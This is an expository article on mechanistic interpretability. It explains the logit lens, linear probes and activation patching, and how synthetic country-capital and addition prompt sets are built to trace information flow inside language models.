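# Using synthetic fact-recall and arithmetic prompts to study information flow inside language models

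## Transformers and the two kinds of test prompt

A language model is a neural network that scores every possible continuation of a piece of text. A competent model gives "Paris" the highest score after "The capital of France is" and "8" the highest score after "2+5+1=". Both prompts are easy for current models. Researchers use them in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internal states how it computes its outputs, rather than to measure ability. The prompts suit this work because they are short and the right answer is never in doubt. A probe dataset is a small, controlled set of such prompts, made to test one ability and with a known right answer for every item.

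Neither prompt contains its answer ("Paris" for the prompt about France, "8" for the sum), so for both we can ask where inside the model the answer comes from and by what route it reaches the last token, the only position from which the model can produce it.

### From prompt to answer

Almost every language model in wide use is a transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. "The capital of France is" is usually five tokens. A token's place in the sequence is called its token position. At each position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which it updates at each layer.

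Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the account that later work builds on. At each position, the stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that word or fragment. Each layer computes something from the stream's current contents and adds the result to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it out.

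For token position *i* and layer *ℓ*, in notation adapted from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the update has two steps:

$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell})$$

Here *h* is the residual stream and *m* is its value halfway through the layer. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that barely affects the additive structure for any fixed input.

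The route an answer can take depends on the inputs inside the brackets. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) takes only the state at position *i*. It multiplies that state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix, separately at every position. Attention takes only the states at position *i* and all earlier positions, and it is the only way for information to move between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little more. Given the prompt about France, it could only guess what tends to come after "is".

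An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j\, W_{OV}$$

The weights *a*, which sum to 1, determine how much the head takes from each position, while the matrix *W* determines what the head takes and the form in which it passes that on. An experiment can interfere with either one without changing the other.

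After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with a term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, this lets researchers measure the direct contribution of every component. But a component can also contribute indirectly. A head that only carries "France" to the last position, for a later MLP to use, may add almost nothing to the logit for "Paris", yet the model could answer incorrectly without it.

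In the prompt about France, the model must predict the answer at "is", whose embedding holds nothing about any country, so an attention head at some layer must copy information there from the position of "France". The formula doesn't specify what the head copies. It could copy the identity of the country, which an MLP at "is" could turn into "Paris". Or an MLP could produce "Paris" at the position of "France", and the head could copy that answer to "is". Word order narrows the possibilities, because the state at "France" can draw on "capital" only when "capital" comes first, as it does here but not in "France has as its capital".

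The sum has more parts, because the digits 2, 5 and 1 are at three separate positions and the result has to appear at "=". A model might add 2 and 5 early and pass on the 7, or it might bring all three digits to the "=" and add them there. Both methods give 8, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model uses.

### Reading a state: the logit lens and the linear probe

The simplest way to look at an intermediate state is to skip the remaining layers. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, multiplied intermediate states by the unembedding matrix as though they were final ones, a method now known as the logit lens:

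$$\text{logits}^{\ell} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell})$$

The post *interpreting GPT* applied this to the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This version has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers usually gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type. By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the list. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers gave "oreceptor" and later ones gave "oregressive".

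This is not guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its states at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, but the lens would then produce gibberish. According to *interpreting GPT*, the lens works because layers only add to the stream and training favours many small changes over a few large ones, so states tend to keep one format throughout.

Some models keep to a common format less well. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that in BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the lens often returned the input token itself for more than half of the earlier layers. One remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues warn that such a correction can hide intermediate steps because it aims at the final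 answer. This is a drawback for researchers looking for an intermediate result, such as a 7 that appears before the final answer of 8.

A newer remedy is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change in a state at a given layer affects the model's present and future outputs, averages that effect over a thousand prompts, and uses the average to translate the state into words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gave its most informative readings between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that even at its best settings, the Jacobian lens ranked the right token roughly a hundred times lower than the plain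 logit lens did. The method may need a larger or more recent model than GPT-2, but two attempts are too few to tell.

All of these lenses translate a state into vocabulary. Many quantities of interest, such as whether an addition involves a carry, have no obvious word. For these researchers use a linear probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained on the model's states:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

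The researcher collects states from many prompts, labels each with the quantity to be predicted, fits *W* and *b*, and tests the probe on held-out prompts. The function *g* is the identity in a regression and a softmax in a classifier. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) treats the logit lens as closely related to the linear probe, since both multiply a state by a matrix. The lens uses the model's own output weights, whereas the probe learns its weights from labels. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, someone must therefore decide in advance what the probe should look for.

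One kind of linear probe can miss information that another kind finds. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums of two three-digit numbers in the form "a+b=" and tried to read the first digit of the result from the model's internal state at "=". A regression that predicted the digit as a single quantity from 0 to 9 did badly at every layer. A classifier with a separate set of weights for each digit reached more than 90% accuracy in the last layers.

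### Readable information need not be used

Sun and colleagues also give the clearest example in arithmetic of why reading information from a model's state does not prove that the model uses it to answer. They balanced their 800 sums so that the model got half of them wrong. They then trained classifiers to recover the correct first digit rather than the one the model gave, and the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. A classifier that only picked up the model's own answer would have been right about half the time. So on most of the sums the model got wrong, its state held enough information to recover the correct digit, even though the model gave a different one.

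The classifier might have learned to add, using a state that held only the two input numbers. To check this, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where small nonlinear classifiers could already recover each digit of the inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy. The classifiers could not recover the digit of the result there, though they should have been able to if they were doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later states probably contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the classifier cleans up and the model's output step does not.

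There is a similar gap for facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that models encode more factual knowledge than they express. In one extreme case, the right answer could be identified perfectly from a model's internal states, but the model almost never generated it, even over many attempts. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing.

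*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) also found a gap between what a probe can read and what affects the answer, this time in snapshots of six Pythia models taken throughout training. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, a linear probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly in every model. Xun then pushed the model's internal state along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with that of equally large pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, there was no detectable difference. The test is narrow, since a model could use the same information in another direction or at another layer, and a repeat on the OLMo-2 models gave only weak support. Still, it shows that a direction good for reading a variable need not be good for controlling it.

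The size of the gap depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared how well a linear reading recovered the category above a given concept with how strongly the same directions controlled the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both, while Qwen3 14B often scored reasonably well on reading but low on control.

The logit lens has the same limitation. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Information that later layers depend on may also never appear as a top-ranked token. To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and observe the output. One method is activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the corresponding state from another.

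### Recall and computation

Researchers study capitals and sums side by side because naming a capital requires recalling a fact, while a sum can be solved by calculation. Someone who understood every word of "The capital of France is" but knew no geography could not complete the sentence. A model has to retrieve the link between France and Paris from its weights, the numbers set during training. The answer to "2+5+1=" follows from the prompt itself, so anyone who can add can work it out without having seen that sum before.

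The contrast is less clear for small numbers. There are only 1,000 ways to add three single digits, and a model trained on much of the public web could store many of them as it stores capitals. A correct "8" is therefore weak evidence of adding. Theory does not rule out storage either. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that no transformer of a certain idealised kind can handle arithmetic problems of unlimited length with a fixed margin of confidence, but problems of bounded length remain possible. Storage is less plausible for three-digit sums. Sun and colleagues drew their initial sample from the 320,400 pairs whose sum stays below 1,000, though a network with some two billion weights might still be able to store that many.

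A high score does not show whether a model computed its answers. Dziri and colleagues (2023), whose work *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reviews, showed that models can do well on multi-step problems by matching patterns, and then fail on systematically altered versions. Recall also involves a little computation. "France" leads to "Paris" after "capital" and to "euro" after "currency", so the network has to combine the country with the relation.

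*Beyond Fixed Directions* also accepts a claim by Hong and colleagues (2025) that a single direction in a model's states can separate prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recall. Like any linear reading, this shows that the model's states differ between the two kinds of prompt. Testing whether different components process them requires intervening on the model.

Prompts about capitals and small sums are practical because their answers, and often their intermediate steps, can be named. If "7" or "Texas" appears in the logit lens output, a researcher can tell whether it fits the computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden multi-step computation, uses its tasks for this reason and limits its claims to tasks that break cleanly into such steps.

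### Three meanings of "synthetic"

Researchers call a good deal of this material "synthetic", and they mean at least three things by it.

Often only the wording of a prompt is artificial. Rai and colleagues explain intervention experiments with the pair "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". The facts are real, the template is fixed, and the model is an ordinary one that learned its geography from ordinary text. Computer-generated sums given to such a model are also prompts of this kind. Researchers can use these prompts to study a model that people might use, but they seldom know how often, or in what words, each fact appeared in the training data.

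In other studies, the facts themselves are artificial. A researcher invents a person, gives her a birthplace and an employer, trains a model on sentences about her, and then asks it about her. Since the person does not exist, the model cannot have learned about her anywhere else. The researcher also controls how many times each fact appears and in how many phrasings. This lets researchers study how facts get into the weights, which prompts about capital cities cannot show by themselves.

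Sometimes the model itself is artificial, trained only on the test task. Barez and colleagues cite work of this kind on ordinary addition and on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers have some hope of explaining every part of such a small network. But a network trained only on addition doesn't have to use the same components for other subjects such as grammar or geography, so a general language model may add quite differently.

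## How country-capital and addition datasets are built

Studies that use capitals or sums need prompts that differ only in ways the researcher has chosen. Simple programs write most of these prompt sets. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: choose a relation, sample items related in that way, and put them into templates. A template is a fixed sentence with slots, such as "The capital of X is". For experiments on internal states, the researcher also looks for answers that take a single token, keeps the prompts the model answers correctly, pairs each one with a near-copy that has a different answer, and sets some material aside for testing.

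### The capitals: 225 prompts

A suitable relation gives each item one clear answer, and a suitable template ends just before that answer. "Capital" works well, but "continent" works less well because there are so few continents that a guess is often right. For this reason, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, left out relations in which a few answers covered most items.

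In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) used capitals to trace recall in GPT-2 and other models. They wrote 15 templates, including "As we all know, the capital of X is" and "Don't forget, the capital of X is", and put each of 15 countries into every template to make 225 prompts.

The prompts vary less than that number suggests, because they cover only 15 facts and all 15 templates end with "the capital of X is". A new template therefore tests little more than a new opening phrase. This may be a weak test, since *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that, in models trained on invented capitals, unrelated text before a request mattered little, while the request's last few words could decide whether the model found the answer. Lv and colleagues also wrote a second set of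 templates that changes the request itself, as in "As we all know, X's capital is". *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains a much larger set, with 3,552 cities and 150 templates for asking about their country, language, continent and other attributes.

The next step is to check the answers against the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A model produces one token at a time, so the state at "is" is used directly to predict only the first token of the answer. The list in Lv and colleagues' paper includes "Washington. D.C.", which most tokenisers would split into several tokens, so the logit for the first token would measure only part of the answer.

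The researcher then runs the model and keeps the prompts it gets right. Huang and colleagues do this because they want to explain why models succeed, and because different methods might handle wrong answers differently. But according to Lv and colleagues, GPT-2 small tends to continue "The capital of X is" with a safe choice such as "not". A filter that accepts only the model's top prediction would discard such a prompt even if the correct capital came a close second. Researchers can address this by putting a solved example before the prompt or by comparing only the possible answers. In one of their measures, Jang and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model ranked it first among 2,000 candidate capitals.

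### Pairing each prompt with a counterfactual

A counterfactual prompt changes one item in the original prompt, so the correct answer changes in a known way. For example, "The capital of Italy is" is a counterfactual for "The capital of France is". If both country names are single tokens, the two prompts have the same length and their token positions match one to one.

In Lv and colleagues' set, each of the 15 countries can pair with 14 others in each of 15 templates, giving 15 × 14 × 15 = 3,150 ordered pairs. Order matters because moving a state from the Italy prompt into the France prompt is a different experiment from the reverse. Both prompts in a pair use the same template because opening phrases differ in length, which changes the country's position.

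Lv and colleagues replaced a state with its average over many prompts that used the same template but named other countries. This removes the information about France without putting any one country in its place, so it should lower the score for "Paris" but gives no reason to expect "Rome". Taking the replacement state from a single paired prompt about Italy allows the more specific prediction that the model will answer "Rome".

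Close matching matters because any other difference between the prompts could also explain the result. For example, the 2025 paper *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* compares 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts, all built from countries, capitals and continents. Its example recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?", and its example reasoning prompt is a 17-word question that states that France is in Europe and then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning example is almost three times as long as the recall example and contains its own answer, although the paper describes the two sets as equal in length and difficulty. A difference in the model's states could therefore come from length or copying rather than reasoning.

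Kumon and Yanaka (2026) needed a comparison task for their study of grammar, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, so they paired "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of". Only one word changes, and its distance from the answer is similar to the distance in their grammatical sentences.

### The sums: a thousand chains

For addition, the researcher chooses an operation and a range of numbers. Three digits from 0 to 9, in the form "2+5+1=", give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chains. Their sums run from 0 to 27, so there are 28 possible answers, but some are far more common than others. Only 0+0+0 gives 0 and only 9+9+9 gives 27. The commonest sums are 13 and 14, with 75 chains each. For 13, the count is

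$$\binom{15}{2} - 3\binom{5}{2} = 105 - 30 = 75$$

The first term counts every ordered way to write 13 as a sum of three whole numbers of 0 or more, and the second subtracts those in which one number exceeds 9. A model that always answered "13" would thus score 7.5%, about twice the 3.6% it would score if all 28 answers were equally common. The baseline for accuracy on this set is therefore 7.5%.

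Each chain has 27 counterfactuals that differ from it in exactly one digit and therefore have a different sum from it. The set contains 27,000 such ordered pairs.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used almost the same design in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, with three numbers from 1 to 10, which also gives 1,000 inputs, each six tokens long. They first trained GPT-2 small further until it solved the task perfectly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that without extra training the model got 0% of their addition prompts right, compared with 96% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts use every pair of one- and two-digit numbers in six templates, four in words and two in figures. Including subtraction, there are about 75,000 in total.

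### Setting items and templates aside

A method with adjustable parts, such as a linear probe, can overfit to the countries or wordings in its training data, and it may generalize to new examples of one but not the other. To test for each separately, Huang and colleagues split their data in two ways. The first split puts half the cities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, with the same templates in all three. The second divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the cities the same.

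A harder test changes both the country and the template, but a small dataset leaves few prompts for it. Suppose a researcher withholds 4 of the 15 countries and 4 of the 15 templates in Lv and colleagues' dataset from training. That leaves 121 prompts for training and only 16 in which both the country and the template are new. In the other 88, only one of the two is new.

For their grammar study, Kumon and Yanaka drew one test set from an entirely separate vocabulary. Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set, which researchers can use only by submitting their results. This makes it harder to tune a method to the test, even unintentionally.

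### Why these prompts suit interventions

The main advantage is that the researcher can work out the expected answer before changing anything. Suppose we copy some internal state from a run on "6+3+4=" into a run on "2+5+1=". Pîslar and colleagues list seven things such a state might hold in a three-number sum, and here each one predicts a different answer:

| What the copied state holds | Resulting calculation | Expected answer |
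|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 2 + 5 + 1 | 8 |
| First number | 6 + 5 + 1 | 12 |
| Second number | 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 |
| Third number | 2 + 5 + 4 | 11 |
| Sum of the first two | 9 + 1 | 10 |
| Sum of the last two | 2 + 7 | 9 |
| Sum of the first and third | 10 + 5 | 15 |
| Complete sum | 13 | 13 |

A badly chosen pair lacks this advantage. If the copied state came from "4+3+6=", the first two numbers would still add up to 7, so the answer would stay at 8 whether the model used that partial sum or used nothing from the state.

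With facts, a researcher can also predict which answers should stay the same after replacing part of a model's state. Huang and colleagues look for the part that encodes a city's continent. Replacing that part with its value for Tokyo should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia", but leave "French" as the answer to "People in Paris speak".

Copying states between runs is simple when the prompts have the same number of tokens, because the state at the fourth token in one run goes to the fourth token in the other. The parts of a prompt can also vary independently. In ordinary text, a mention of France often comes with other clues, such as French names, but in these datasets any country can go into any template and any digit into any slot. Real facts limit this freedom because changing the country also changes the capital, so researchers can pair countries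 and capitals freely only if they invent the facts.

A researcher can also run all 1,000 chains instead of a sample and list every exception. Scoring needs no judgement because each prompt has one correct answer. However, such tasks are easy. Ni and colleagues point out that even the smallest GPT-2 can solve some popular ones perfectly, so researchers can learn little from them about where stronger models fail.

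### Capitals a model can guess

Some capitals contain the country's name, as Mexico City does, so a model can get most of the answer by copying the name instead of recalling the capital. The list of 367 capitals of countries, states and provinces in *Reading Between the Dots* therefore leaves out places that share all or most of their name with their capital. Partial resemblances, such as Brazil and Brasília, are harder to filter.

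A model could also answer with the country's largest or best-known city. Naming the largest city would be correct for 11 of the 15 countries in Lv and colleagues' list, all except China, the United States, Canada and Australia. Researchers can control for this by scoring such countries separately and checking whether the model ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra".

Sometimes a prompt's wording alone suggests an answer. Saynova and colleagues test for this by replacing the subject with a neutral word, as in "It is the capital city of". If the original answer is still among the model's top ten predictions, they mark it as possibly due to the wording. They also asked GPT-2 XL which places invented towns were the capitals of. The model produced 938 confident completions, giving the same answer across several phrasings, that they could not explain with any of their filters. They suspect that the sound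 or spelling of a town's name suggests a country.

Some countries appear in training data far more often than others, so a difference between a model's results for France and Burundi may reflect how often each fact appeared in training. Saynova and colleagues use Wikipedia page views as a proxy for those counts and treat facts about little-viewed subjects as unlikely to be memorised. Grouping countries by page views at least shows whether a result holds only for the well-known ones.

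Different capitals can also begin with the same token. San José and San Salvador probably both start with "San", so we can't tell from a high logit for that token which city the model has retrieved. Jang and colleagues therefore made sure every capital in their main experiments had a unique first token, and they tested capitals with shared first tokens separately.

### Memory, carries and the splitting of numbers

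A model may have memorised the answers to small sums. *Too Big to Think* (2025) controls for this by training small models from scratch on single-digit additions and subtractions, withholding every problem that combines 5 and 7, such as 5+7 and 7−5. A correct answer to one of these problems cannot have been memorised from training. Researchers who study existing models cannot withhold sums from training, so they use larger numbers instead.

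Carries make it harder to predict how changing one digit will affect the answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Modular Arithmetic* by choosing sums like 347+231, where each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits above it. If they replace the units part of the model's computation for 347+231 with the units part from 261+512, whose answer ends in 3, the model's answer should change from 578 to 573. Only 108,900 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers add without a carry, about a third of the pairs whose sum is below 1,000. Results from these pairs may not hold for sums with carries, so Baeumel and colleagues also tested those separately.

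Mueller and colleagues provide counterfactuals that change particular digits or carries, but their published example changes both at once. It replaces 27+64=91 with 24+64=88, which changes the last digit of the first number and also removes the carry from the units column. Changing 27 to 28 would have changed the digit but kept the carry.

The largest practical difference between models is how they split numbers into tokens. Newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen and the earliest Llama models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). For longer numbers, Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0 (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). The tokeniser in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups them from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567.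 Each group of three then always covers the same places, such as thousands or units.

In "2+5+1=" every input number is a single digit, so only the answer can be split into several tokens. "13" is one token for Llama 3 but two for Gemma 2, which changes the baseline if a researcher scores only the first token. Of the 1,000 chains, 660 have sums from 10 to 19 and three add up to 1, so for a model that uses one token per digit, the correct first token is "1" in 663 cases. Always guessing "1" then scores 66.3%, while the best constant guess scores 7.5% when each sum is one token.

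Mueller and colleagues avoid this by letting the model write as many tokens as the answer has digits and requiring all of them to match. A researcher could instead keep only the 220 chains with sums below 10, but 55 of these add up to 9, so always guessing 9 would score 25%. With larger inputs, the numbers should also have equal digit counts, because a digit-by-digit tokeniser gives 7+5 and 42+5 different lengths and their positions don't line up.

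How numbers are split into tokens also affects what a model has to compute before it writes anything. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit addition and varied separately how inputs and outputs were split. They wrote numbers backwards, units first, so that no digit depended on a later one. In models that wrote one digit at a time, linear probes at "=" could read only the first digit of the result, with accuracy near chance for the others. In models that wrote the whole number at once, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. How the inputs were split made little difference.

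Two models can therefore hold different information at "=" simply because their next tokens cover different amounts of the answer. This difference may be smaller when numbers are written in the usual order, since the first digit can then depend on a carry from later ones. Researchers can control for this by reporting how each model splits numbers and comparing models that split them the same way. However, the same study surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that about 10% reported how their models split numbers, while 69% compared models that split them differently without mentioning it.

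### What remains after wrong answers are removed

Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly can change which task the researcher is studying. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stripped-down version of a model could still do arithmetic, and measured faithfulness as its accuracy on prompts the full model had answered correctly. Llama 3 8B solved 99.4% of their A+B+C prompts but only 29.6% of their A−B+C prompts, so its faithfulness score for A−B+C covers less than a third of the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B solved 97.7% of the A−B+C prompts, so the two models' scores on that task are based on very different shares of the prompts.

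The prompts left after filtering for correct answers are probably not a random sample. If a model often fails at sums that require carrying, the filter removes many of those sums. Researchers can address this by reporting accuracy on the full set of prompts, as Mamidanna and colleagues do, and by comparing the mix of digits, carries and answers before and after filtering. They should also analyze wrong answers separately, as Sun and colleagues did.

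Filtering factual prompts for correct answers can also keep some that the model answered without recalling the fact. GPT-2 XL correctly answers 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a widely used set of factual prompts. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers may rest on cues in the wording or the name. About 365, including some of the same 510, concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact.

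They then ran the same intervention on a mixed set in which only a third of the prompts involved genuine recall. The average looked like the result for recall alone, though the other two-thirds behaved differently when tested separately. To control for this, they ask for each fact in several ways and require the same answer to appear among the model's top three for at least five phrasings. They also check for cues and popularity, and analyse recalled facts separately from guesses.

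## Changing a model's activations and measuring the effect

Researchers use matched pairs of prompts for activation patching, which some papers call interchange intervention or causal tracing.

### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. For France and Italy, they are:

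1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of France is" and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the prompt about Italy again, but the researcher overwrites one state with its saved value from the clean run. Later layers then compute from the new value.

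The overwritten state can be the residual stream at one position and layer, or the output of a single MLP or attention head. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every candidate state and compare the effects.

Most patches only move the answer part of the way, so researchers need a scale. Let LD be the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The recovery score is

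$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

Suppose LD is +6 in the clean run, −5 in the counterfactual run and +3.8 in the patched run. The score is then (3.8 + 5) / (6 + 5) = 0.8, so the patch closes 80% of the gap in LD between the two prompts. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Scores for different states don't have to add up to 1, because a state late in the network already includes the effects of earlier ones.

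The score can also rise when a patch carries no information about France. If the patch broke the model so that "Paris" and "Rome" got equal logits, LD would be 0 and the score would be 5/11, or about 0.45. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. A patch that carries the right information should raise the "Paris" logit as well as lower the "Rome" logit.

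Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use the same ratio with only the correct answer's logit and call it "faithfulness". Their score increases when an intervention raises every logit at once, and it is unaffected by a drop in the wrong answer's logit. Mamidanna and colleagues used "faithfulness" for a kind of accuracy, so two faithfulness scores may not be comparable.

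A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Patching between the France and Italy prompts cannot reveal a component that makes the model answer with a city, since both prompts call for a city. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces where it represents the language. To trace the requested attribute, they compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

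### Restoring a state and damaging one

The three-run procedure above restores a clean state in a run that would otherwise answer "Rome", which tests whether that state is sufficient to bring back the answer "Paris". A researcher can also copy a state from the Italy run into the France run and see whether the model stops answering "Paris", which tests whether the replaced state is necessary for that answer.

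The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit for "Prize" when it receives both words. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Damaging either the head or the neuron in the clean run stops the model from answering "Prize", so both are necessary. In the random-word run, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the second word is still wrong.

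The effect of restoring the neuron also depends on the head, because the neuron's restored value comes from the clean run, in which the head had already supplied "Nobel". In general, restoring a late state also restores the results of all the earlier steps that fed into it.

Suppose two heads both copy "France" to the last position and either one is enough. Restoring either head brings "Paris" back, but damaging one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who only damaged components one at a time would miss both heads. Real models contain such backup components. Some become active only after another component fails, which is called self-repair.

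Whether a restored state is sufficient also depends on the pair of prompts. If restoring one state is enough to produce "Paris", the rest of the run still supplies everything the two prompts share, including the request for a capital. To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend damaging every component outside it at once, with prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

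### Ablation by zero, mean and resampling

Ablation removes a component's contribution from an otherwise normal run, and the result depends on what the researcher replaces it with. For example, if a component adds 10 units along some direction for the France prompt, the researcher could replace them with the 8 units it adds for the Italy prompt or the 9 it adds on average across all countries.

| Type of ablation | Replacement value | Change from 10 | What the researcher removes |
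|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | The whole contribution |
| Mean | 9 | −1 | What sets France apart from the average country |
| Resampling | 8, from the Italy prompt | −2 | What sets France apart from Italy |

If later layers work properly only when they receive about 9 units, zero ablation could ruin the answer even though most of what it removed was unrelated to France. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, treats zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning for most components.

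An average activation can also be unnatural. If a model represents the ten digits as points around a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't represent any digit. Resampling avoids this by using a replacement from a real prompt. This is the same operation as a damaging patch, and researchers often repeat it with many prompts so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues use a context-aware form of mean ablation to study chains of additions.

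### Blocking a route between positions

Patching and ablation change a component's output, while attention knockout blocks one token position from reading another. An attention head computes a score for every position it can read and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. To block "is" from reading "France", the researcher sets the score for "France" to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. Researchers usually do this for every head in a group of neighbouring layers, then shift the group up through the network and repeat.

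If blocking layers 10 to 14 lowers the logit for "Paris" but blocking layers 20 to 24 does not, this suggests that the necessary information from "France" has reached "is" by layer 20. The experiment does not show whether that information is the country's identity or the answer itself.

In "The capital of France is", "is" comes straight after the country, so no other position can pass the information along. In "France has as its capital", information about France could also reach the last position through the words in between, so the researcher may have to block several routes. Knockout also makes the head copy more from everywhere else. If a head gave "France" a weight of 0.4, the remaining weights add up to 0.6, and the softmax scales them up by two thirds so that they sum to 1. Blocking an unimportant position in the same way gives a useful comparison.

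Path patching changes the input to only one component, whereas an ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed state. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can change what component B receives from component A by taking B's usual input, subtracting A's clean output and adding A's counterfactual output.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways that components A and B can affect a model's answer. In the first, A affects the answer only through B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, and B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens that effect. Ordinary patching of A or B changes the answer in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher can change only the direct path from A to the output, which changes the answer only in the second case.

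### Patching part of a state

The state at "is" can hold the country, the requested relation and much else, and copying the whole state moves all of it. Subspace patching copies only chosen directions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write it as

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

Here *h_o* is the state in the original run, *h_c* is the state in the counterfactual run, and the columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying a state by *R* transposed gives its coordinates along those vectors. The formula replaces the original state's coordinates with those of the counterfactual state and leaves the rest of the original state unchanged.

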